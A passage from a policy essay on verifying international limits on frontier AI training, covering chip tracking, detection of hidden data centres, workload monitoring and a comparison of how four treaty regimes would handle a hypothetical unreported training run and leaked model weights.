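Electricity use gives a rough cross-check. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten allow about a kilowatt per chip to cover the whole site's power use. At that rate, 100,000 chips would use about 70 gigawatt-hours in 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would use the same total over 290 days, but it would draw a steady 10 megawatts, which would be much harder to notice.

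### Following chips from the factory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory, give it a unique identifier, track it to a declared data centre, and later count a random sample there to check that the chips had not been moved. This would require access to the factories and data centres more than new technology.

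Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and that public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If somebody gathered a million chips like those in the example, they could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in three days. Gathering 1% of them, or 10,000 chips, is more plausible, and the same run would then take 290 days.

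A chip's owner may not be its user, because many companies rent computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, inspecting data centres by video, and auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. It describes the first two as relatively established and the cloud audits as new. Using these checks to enforce export controls would also let governments find out which ones work before an AI agreement depended on them.

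Chips could also report their location. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a hundredth of a second means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can defeat the check by having another machine answer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys against a capable state.

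### Looking for undeclared sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has cooling towers or very large chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Satellite searches are worse at finding smaller data centres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of those. Electricity records are also an unreliable way to identify data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial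 Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre.

Satellite monitoring suits a limit of $10^{26}$ operations fairly well, because a site small enough to escape detection would need most of a year to reach it. A limit of $10^{24}$ is too low for this method, since 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building would reach it in a month. Both comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

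Searches would also have to be frequent. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. A developer could build such a site and finish a 29-day training run between two annual searches.

Nuclear inspectors had the same trouble with undeclared sites. The IAEA's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though those systems faced few serious attempts at cheating.

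### Checking what the known chips did

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and watch the gates. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that left it. Similar checks at a data centre would show that no chips had gone missing, but not what the chips had been used to compute.

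Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator shows that its chips were too busy with permitted work to have carried out a forbidden run. If the 100,000 chips in the example work all year, they perform about $1.26 \times 10^{27}$ operations. A forbidden run of $10^{26}$ operations would take only 8% of that, so inspectors would need to account for more than 92% of the site's work. But developers often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at $10^{25}$ operations may have taken $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. An honest operator could therefore leave a third of its operations unexplained.

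Inspectors could confirm that a declared training run took place by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data, code and settings. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run, but it requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's most valuable secrets. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different equipment, which makes a match harder to judge.

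*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to inspectors. A device on the incoming and outgoing cables turns each piece of data into a short fingerprint. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a protected facility for checking.

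If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, the chance that $k$ random checks find at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handles. If one in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%. The method is therefore much better at finding systematic false reporting than rare false records.

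Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of an undeclared run out of the building, but would not directly stop the run. Inspectors would still have to make sure that there were no other cables or transmitters.

Another method measures the electric current that each chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it on one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, then used the recordings to build a program that flags anything different. Without being given any examples of AI training, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

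This is a good result for a method that earlier researchers had proposed but apparently never tested in this form. But the model had only 168 million weights, and a real data centre has many thousands of chips. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run uses thousands of chips, inspectors could reduce that number by looking for alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has tested this.

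The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the program raised constant alarms, so inspectors would notice the problem. But if an operator corrupted the recording, the program could fail to detect training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, which would require at least temporary access to the chips and the code.

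Inspectors could avoid examining code by limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, while a much smaller group can answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones. The chips would remain useful for text, but the limit could interfere with services that handle images or video. Better methods for training over slow links could also make the limit ineffective.

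Finally, chips could keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues consider this the most direct view of that work available, but expect current security features to have flaws that a determined state could exploit. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Placing a separate monitoring device beside each chip, in a case that shows or prevents tampering, would avoid replacing the chips, but companies would have to make and install very large numbers of these devices.

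### Testing the right model without copying it

An evaluator could confirm that a developer has supplied the right model by using chips that run a program in a protected area that neither the chip's operator nor the evaluator can see into. The developer loads its weights, the evaluator loads the test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the weights, which the evaluator can compare with that of the model customers use.

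Britain's AI Security Institute has used this kind of protection in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Scher and Thiergart consider the basic problem nearly solved in theory. In late 2024, however, the protection on Nvidia's H100 worked for only one chip at a time, and the most capable models are far too large to fit on one chip. Developers also often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a small change produces a different fingerprint. A secure record of every change would help evaluators decide whether to test again.

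A thorough evaluation may also require training the model further to bring out hidden abilities, which is harder to arrange in a sealed system than a fixed list of questions. An inspector working inside the developer's offices could do it sooner, but with a greater risk to the developer's secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and better equipment would only partly remove it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

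Many people know what happens in a large AI project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employee who reports a violation does not stand out. Inspectors could also offer anonymity and financial rewards. Scher and Thiergart add guarantees of asylum, since the employer may be the employee's own government.

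Employees can notice things that instruments cannot detect, such as an order to hide a test result. They could also reveal attempts to interfere with the instruments. But a government might staff a secret project with a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, so it is hard to estimate how often whistleblowing would work. Such a project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more engineering work. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do this work to report violations, though a cheating developer could remove that training.

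### Why a fixed limit weakens

Any fixed limit on compute goes out of date as training methods improve. The threshold in the withdrawn American rule on model weights would have done so too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, an ability that now takes $10^{26}$ operations to train would take $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years, and a site with 10,000 of the illustrative chips would need about a month instead of 290 days. To keep covering that ability, governments would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level within those two years.

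Developers can also split a training run across several data centres, as Google did with its early Gemini models. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have the same total computing power as one site with 100,000, and a state trying to evade a limit might accept some loss of efficiency. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Harack and colleagues assume that a run can be split with little penalty, so they design their checks for small data centres as well as large ones.

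A limit on the original training run also does not cover what happens afterwards. Further training can give a finished model new abilities, and some small models already run on a laptop.

Even so, the developer with the most chips also benefits from better methods and will probably stay ahead. Inspectors can therefore oversee the most advanced models of the day by watching the largest runs, although this won't stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading. Baker and colleagues accept this, and see oversight of the largest projects as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

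Finke points out that a cap on compute would not halt progress even if governments set it below what developers now use, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke therefore wants a new organisation to set conditions for raising the cap in stages once development is safer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the cap will need to be lowered. Both could be right, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the cap and better safety methods are a reason to raise it. An agreement would therefore need to give someone the authority to change the cap in either direction.

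### How soon the checks could work

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many checks in late 2024, assuming strong political support:

| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing chip activity with recorded examples | High | Under 2 years |
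| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring device for each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |

Two years later, work on comparing chip activity with recorded examples has got as far as an experiment on a single chip. This is progress, but it suggests that the shorter estimates depend heavily on the political support they assume. Funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure monitoring devices, about the price of 137 AI chips at $30,000 each.

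Researchers disagree about what governments could verify today. Harack and colleagues say that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable now but would be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that many agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access could do much of what the missing technology would do. They differ mainly about access, because Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that the checks must protect those secrets.

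Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites, since a government can always switch off chips it cannot verify. But they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, and switching off a data centre that hospitals and banks depend on would face all three. They think finding hidden sites is the hardest part, though not necessarily the best use of research money, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

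Baker's nuclear history supports starting verification before the technology is complete. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, if the chips had suitable security features and the rules covered only large-scale development.

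### An inspection body for AI

Somebody would have to employ the inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These figures show what governments chose rather than what worked best, but dozens of countries would find it difficult to arrange inspections of one another.

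One proposal is for a new AI organisation, modelled partly on the chemical weapons inspectorate. It would continuously monitor data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that developers volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. Sufficiently unusual data would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally.

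Automatic inspections would address a weakness, but the threshold for triggering them would be contentious. Too low a threshold would waste inspectors' time on false alarms and expose companies' secrets needlessly, while too high a threshold could let a state learn how much it could do without being inspected.

Baker and colleagues point out that national inspectors can draw on their own intelligence agencies, while a neutral body may be slower to set up and have less information. A government might still prefer the neutral body because its inspectors would have less reason to steal what they saw. A possible compromise is a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

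Recruiting AI inspectors would be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also need frequent retraining, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

The number of inspectors needed would depend heavily on the compute limit. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, including many that do no AI work. An inspectorate roughly the size of the IAEA's might be able to cover those. If better algorithms forced governments to include sites as small as 0.1 megawatts, it would have 10,000 to 30,000 sites to consider.

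## The four models applied to the same AI commitment

The four systems are easiest to compare when applied to the same promise. Suppose country A, home to a leading AI developer, promises to report every training run above $10^{26}$ operations and to keep the resulting weights from a list of military users. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting rules. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds, some as low as $10^{21}$.

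A then breaks both parts of the promise. On 31 March 2027 the developer finishes a run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and A does not report it. In April somebody copies the weights of an older model that A did report and gives them to an army on the list. Outsiders cannot tell whether A's government approved the copying or only failed to prevent it. We assume that the members of each system have added the promise to their rules and otherwise follow their usual procedures.

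### The unreported run

Other countries would normally learn of a run from A's own report, and they might wait a long time for it. Wassenaar members exchange licensing totals twice a year, so on that schedule the run would be due in a report around the middle of 2027. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the report for 2027 would be due on 31 May 2028, fourteen months after the run. Under the Paris Agreement, a report due in December 2028 need only cover the years up to 2026, so the run would not have to appear until December 2030. WTO members notify different measures on different schedules, and they often miss the deadlines.

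An AI agreement could easily set shorter deadlines, but these would not help if A left the run out. Under the Wassenaar, Arms Trade Treaty and WTO models, nobody outside A has the job of looking for omissions. Discovery would depend on foreign intelligence, a competitor or an insider, though there could be many insiders. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests interviewing cooling technicians, hardware vendors and data-centre operators as well as AI researchers, because any of them might reveal an undeclared site.

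Paris reviewers do have the job of looking for gaps. They could compare A's figures with its chips and electricity use, and A would normally have two weeks to answer their questions. But they would start from A's own figures and could not enter a data centre. If the developer used a site that A never declared, the report might still look complete.

Suppose another country, B, obtains convincing evidence against A in June 2027. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, B could raise the matter privately or at the annual plenary, where any decision against A would need A's agreement. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, A would have to consult with B but could refuse arbitration. The Paris compliance committee automatically opens a case when a report is missing, but it would need A's consent to examine a report with serious faults. Only a WTO panel could rule on A's conduct without A's consent.

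B would gain little from winning at the WTO. Consultations, a panel and an appeal take about eleven months if everyone keeps to the timetable and the appeal body has members to hear the case. A could then get up to fifteen months to comply. A could file the missing report in August 2029, more than two years after B complained, and would normally face no penalty for the delay. A might also say that the run was for defence and withhold its records under the security exception.

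In the other three systems, the consequences would depend on separate decisions by other governments, such as refusing to sell chips to A. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would have few material reasons to comply, and that a violation would mainly harm their reputation. That seems right for these three systems, but a hidden run wouldn't harm A's reputation until somebody discovered it.

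### The copied weights

The Arms Trade Treaty model looks better suited to the weights, because officials have to decide before a transfer takes place. If the developer applied for a licence to send the weights to the listed army, A would have to refuse, without weighing risks against benefits. A licensing system based on a Wassenaar control list would also give officials a chance to stop the transfer. But both depend on somebody applying for a licence, so they would not give officials that chance if an employee carried the weights out on a portable drive or a foreign spy stole them.

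If A secretly approved the transfer, its reports might not reveal that either. Wassenaar members can report licences as totals without naming the buyers, and parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may leave out national security information.

The developer would be best placed to notice the copying, from its network records, but it might prefer to keep quiet. B's intelligence service might notice that the army was using a model that answered questions much as A's model did. This would be weak evidence, since the army could have trained its own model to imitate A's. It would be much stronger evidence if the two sets of weights had the same digital fingerprint, but B would need the army's copy to compare them, and even a little further training changes the fingerprint.

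A WTO panel rules on what governments do, so B would have to show that A approved the copying or failed in a duty to protect the weights. Under the Arms Trade Treaty's rules on diversion, A would have to take "appropriate measures" once it detected the leak, which might include warning other countries. Paris reviewers could ask about the security measures in A's report but would not investigate the leak. None of these procedures could retrieve the weights, so the army would still have its copy even if A tightened its security and complied from then on.

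The table gives each system's answers to the five questions for A's promise.

| | Wassenaar | Arms Trade Treaty | WTO | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does A promise? | To license exports of the weights and share information about runs | To refuse listed users, assess other buyers and report runs | To notify runs and follow agreed rules on the weights | To report runs and its own measures to protect the weights |
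| Who declares the facts? | A, in confidence to other members | A, once a year, leaving out secrets | A, in notifications; B supplies its own evidence | A, every two years |
| Who checks, and with what access? | Nobody outside A | Nobody outside A | Other members, then a panel that can request documents | Independent experts, who read the report and question officials |
| Who judges a breach? | Nobody, unless A agrees | A itself; arbitrators only if A agrees | A panel, though A can block its ruling by appealing | Experts judge the report but not A's conduct |
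| What follows a breach? | Whatever each member decides for itself | Consultations, with no penalty | Retaliation, if A still does not comply | Questions, advice and publicity |

### Sovereignty, timing and membership

All four systems start from what a government declares about itself, and none sends inspectors into its territory without its consent. Finke argues that a signatory is more likely to violate an AI agreement that leaves it too little freedom, since governments may change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects. Finke therefore recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 treaties. Under such a clause, A could leave before starting a large run instead of hiding it, and the other parties would at least get a warning.

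The four models act at different times. Export licensing and the Arms Trade Treaty's risk assessment come before a transfer, which is the right time to protect model weights because nobody can recall a copy. But they have little bearing on a training run, which need not involve a transfer. The Paris and WTO procedures come after a state has acted or failed to act. That delay is more acceptable for a missing report than for transferred weights, because a late report is still useful.

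The models also differ in who can raise a breach. Any WTO member can complain, but B might keep quiet to avoid a quarrel with A. The Paris compliance committee can take up a missing report without a complaint from another country, which would be valuable in an agreement where few governments want to confront Washington or Beijing.

Only the WTO has both the United States and China as members, and only the WTO authorises retaliation. Governments probably accept its judges partly because membership gives their companies access to foreign markets. Wasil and colleagues found that security agreements also attract members by offering benefits, such as help with the peaceful use of nuclear energy or chemistry. A's promise currently imposes duties without offering any benefits.

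### Where software and data break the comparison

Some of these failures come from weak rules, which negotiators could strengthen, and others come from the nature of software. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) reduces traditional arms verification to four methods: locating items, counting them, measuring them against a threshold, and tracing exports. It concludes that only measurement against a threshold transfers well to software and data.

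Copying defeats counting and makes locating much less useful. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, sending them takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 13 minutes. The chemical weapons inspectorate can launch an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, which leaves a government little time to dismantle a factory. In 12 hours, this connection could carry 54 copies of the weights, one after another.

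An operator could slow this down by limiting how fast the computers that store the weights can send data. At 10 megabits a second, one copy would take about nine days, and monitors would have a better chance of noticing it. But the operator could then serve fewer customers from those computers, and the limit would not stop someone who removed a drive.

A might also be unable to prove its innocence if B wrongly accused it of keeping or passing on a secret copy of the weights. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and points out that developers normally train a model using many copies of the weights on different chips and save more copies along the way. Tamper-proof records would not fully solve this, because someone might extract the weights through physical signals from the chips, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

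Further training can change a model after export. A buyer could take a general model and train it to plan air strikes, so an official who assessed the original would not have assessed the model that the buyer uses. This takes much less computing than the original training. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals records that the draft treaty on superintelligence would forbid further training above $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of A's reporting limit. A site with 100 of the previous section's illustrative chips would reach that limit in 29 days and fit in a shipping container.

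A's promise would have to state whether "the resulting weights" include later versions. If it covers every version, A is responsible for changes made by strangers. If it covers only the original, the listed army could receive a slightly altered copy without a breach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two possible technical remedies: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can train further to unlock dangerous abilities. Either would make stolen weights less useful, but A could not safely base its promise on them until they had withstood attempts by a determined state to defeat them.

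A developer can imitate another company's model without its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI, and says that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges. They allegedly used proxy services to hide where the requests came from, and groups of developers shared subscriptions.

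Ten billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up only 40 gigabytes, a twenty-fifth of the size of the weights in the copying example. The answers also leave the building the same way as answers to ordinary customers. A limit on outgoing data that might reveal theft of the weights would therefore probably miss distillation.

If the listed army trained a model on the answers from A's model, it could get some of the same abilities without A breaking its promise. This technique, called distillation, could also weaken the reporting rule. It can save training time and money, so a capable model might come from a run below $10^{26}$ operations. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut American restrictions on chip sales for a similar reason.

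The army could also use A's model over the internet. The weights would not move, so A would keep its promise as worded while the army got the model's help. Whether this counts as an export under American law is disputed, but resolving that would not settle what A had promised B. Negotiators could extend the promise to cover remote access, which would in some ways be easier to check because hosting a model leaves the developer with records of each connection, whereas a stolen copy of the weights can run without leaving any trace at the developer.

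Reinhold and Reuter explain that networks already process the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time and the amount of data, so an operator only has to store them. Cryptography can link the entries so that later changes are easy to detect. But an army could hide its identity by using a proxy or an anonymity service. Monitors can often tell that someone is using such a service, but they may not find out who it is.

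With training data, much depends on the intended use. A transport ministry could plan roads using a set of aerial photographs in which every lorry is labelled, and an army could use the same set to train a targeting system. An inspector who found the file would therefore learn nothing about compliance. Reinhold and Reuter argue that the same hardware and software serve civilian and military purposes, so that only their use separates the two. The owner can also hide files in what looks like empty space on a disk. Even a list of named users would not fully solve the problem, because an unlisted university might be working for a listed army.

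### What chips and data centres can still show

Researchers have a good reply to much of this, which is that although software is easy to copy, the largest models still come from a few companies that use very large numbers of physical chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that open weights are more like encryption, which also spreads as copied files, than like centrifuges, and concludes that governments should concentrate on hardware. Reinhold and Reuter likewise list things that outsiders can measure around a computing site: its power supply, cooling, network connections and number of maintenance staff.

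This reply works much better for the reporting half of A's promise than for the half about weights. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run it. An inspector looking for the unreported training run is therefore looking for an industrial site, whereas the stolen model might be on one machine in a locked room.

| Promise | How much hardware checks help | Main gap |
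|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations | A great deal | Hidden sites and better training methods |
| Test every large model before release | They show which models need a test | The test may be weak |
| Keep chips from listed users | A great deal for new chips | Smuggling and rented computing power |
| Deny listed users remote access | Somewhat, because few companies host the largest models | Proxies |
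| Keep weights from listed users | Only until a copy leaves | A few chips can run the copy |
| Delete a dangerous model | Very little | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |

Hardware may still limit what a thief can do with the weights. A few chips can run a model for a few users, but an army running thousands of copies at once would need many more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that using AI to automate forbidden research would usually require both a capable model and unmonitored chips. Preventing the spread of weights is therefore useful as a second line of defence even if some leak.

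The hardware argument has two serious limits. One is that governments may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, whose researchers linked more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but, using public information, identified data centres containing only 15% of the total. Inspectors could find more with access to private records. If they tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement began.

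The other is that a fixed limit on operations goes out of date, and nobody knows how quickly. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the fastest rate, an ability that once took $10^{26}$ operations would take $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ after one year, and a site with 1,000 of the illustrative chips would need only seven weeks. Hardware checks would then make the reporting promise verifiable for a year or two at most unless the parties kept lowering the limit, which would require inspectors to find ever smaller sites.

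### Combining parts of several models

No system handles both breaches, so several authors suggest combining systems. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws on precedents including nuclear inspections, climate science assessments and WTO dispute settlement. It is mostly the work of Chinese institutions, with a co-leader from Cambridge, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. This suggests that inspections and binding dispute settlement are at least respectable ideas in China, though it does not commit China or either company to anything. The report calls WTO arbitration binding, which is generous given how easily a losing member can now block a ruling.

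Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which models above a compute limit would need audits of their abilities, the developer's security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Unlike a Paris review, this process could lead to a decision with consequences. But the same institutes would check the evidence, judge it and impose the response, so a government that distrusted their handling of one task might reject all three.

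A different combination would keep those jobs apart. It could take a numerical definition from Wassenaar, common reports and expert reviewers from Paris, and a panel from the WTO. The reviewers could compare A's figures with the results of the chip checks. Suppose reports were due 30 days after each quarter ended, and a developer with no large runs had to say so instead of leaving a blank. A would then have to file a false report by 30 April 2027 to hide its run.

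Frequent reports would also make the run easier to notice. On 100,000 of the illustrative chips, $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take 58 days and use nearly two-thirds of the site's first-quarter capacity. That is about twice the share that an honest operator might leave unexplained because of repeated calculations. If reviewers found the gap by mid-May and A had two weeks to explain it, a panel with a 90-day limit could rule by the end of August, five months after the run. But a careful cheater could spread the run over a whole year, using only 16% of the site's capacity, and the reviewers might not see anything unusual.

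They would sometimes need to visit. Wasil and colleagues describe a useful rule in the chemical weapons treaty. A member can request an inspection of another, and the 41-state Executive Council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority. Under the same rule, A would need 31 votes to keep inspectors out. Like the WTO's rule for setting up panels, this makes action the default. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so if A still refused, the panel would not have to prove what had happened inside the building.

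Changing the limit of $10^{26}$ would need a different procedure from Wassenaar's, where one member can block any change. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that states review a compute limit at least once a year, and cite researchers who want a review every couple of months. Governments could hardly negotiate that often. A technical body could lower the limit by a set amount unless most members objected, though a country that was behind in AI might see each reduction as a way to keep it behind.

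For the weights, the combination would have to work almost entirely in advance. A would assess each recipient, as under the Arms Trade Treaty, and reviewers would inspect the developer's security before training instead of after a leak. Foreign customers would normally get remote access instead of a copy, with short licences and connection records. Barnett suggests a similar approach for chips, with fewer sales to small buyers and cloud access for them instead, which keeps the hardware in a few large sites. Customers would then depend on suppliers who could cut them off, so some would turn to open-weight models.

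Adding a panel to Paris-style reporting raises the same difficulty as proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement" with penalties. If the panel could use the reports to authorise retaliation, officials would have reason to report less. The reporting half of A's promise partly avoids this problem, because A keeps that half by reporting a large run honestly. The agreement could reserve penalties for missing reports, false reports and refused inspections. A promise to stay below a limit would be harder to combine with candid reporting, because an honest report could prove a breach.
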